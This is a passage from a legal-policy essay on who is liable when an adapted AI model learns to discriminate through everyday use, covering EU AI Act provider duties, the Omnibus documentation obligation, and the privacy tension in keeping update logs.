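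Liability is difficult to assign because the people who change a system may know little about it. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change unintentionally and was the least able to notice it. The developer understands the technology best but no longer controls what the model learns.

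Under the AI Act, a third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, and can be fined for refusing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

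These rules work best when somebody deliberately changes the system. It would be harsh to treat the insurance agent as the new provider just for using the product normally. A better candidate is whichever company decided that customers' use would alter the model, since it could have limited the learning, tested its results or switched it off. Wilf-Townsend similarly expects that regulators may want to control how developers let their models change, and sees a strong case for holding users responsible when they deliberately train a model to break the law.

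Deciding such a case would require evidence of which company's update, or which period of use, introduced the discrimination. A detailed update log could provide that evidence, but it might also contain the insurance records of the agent's clients. The company keeping the log would have to limit who can read those records and how long it keeps them. If it deleted them too early, it might be impossible to prove where the discrimination began.
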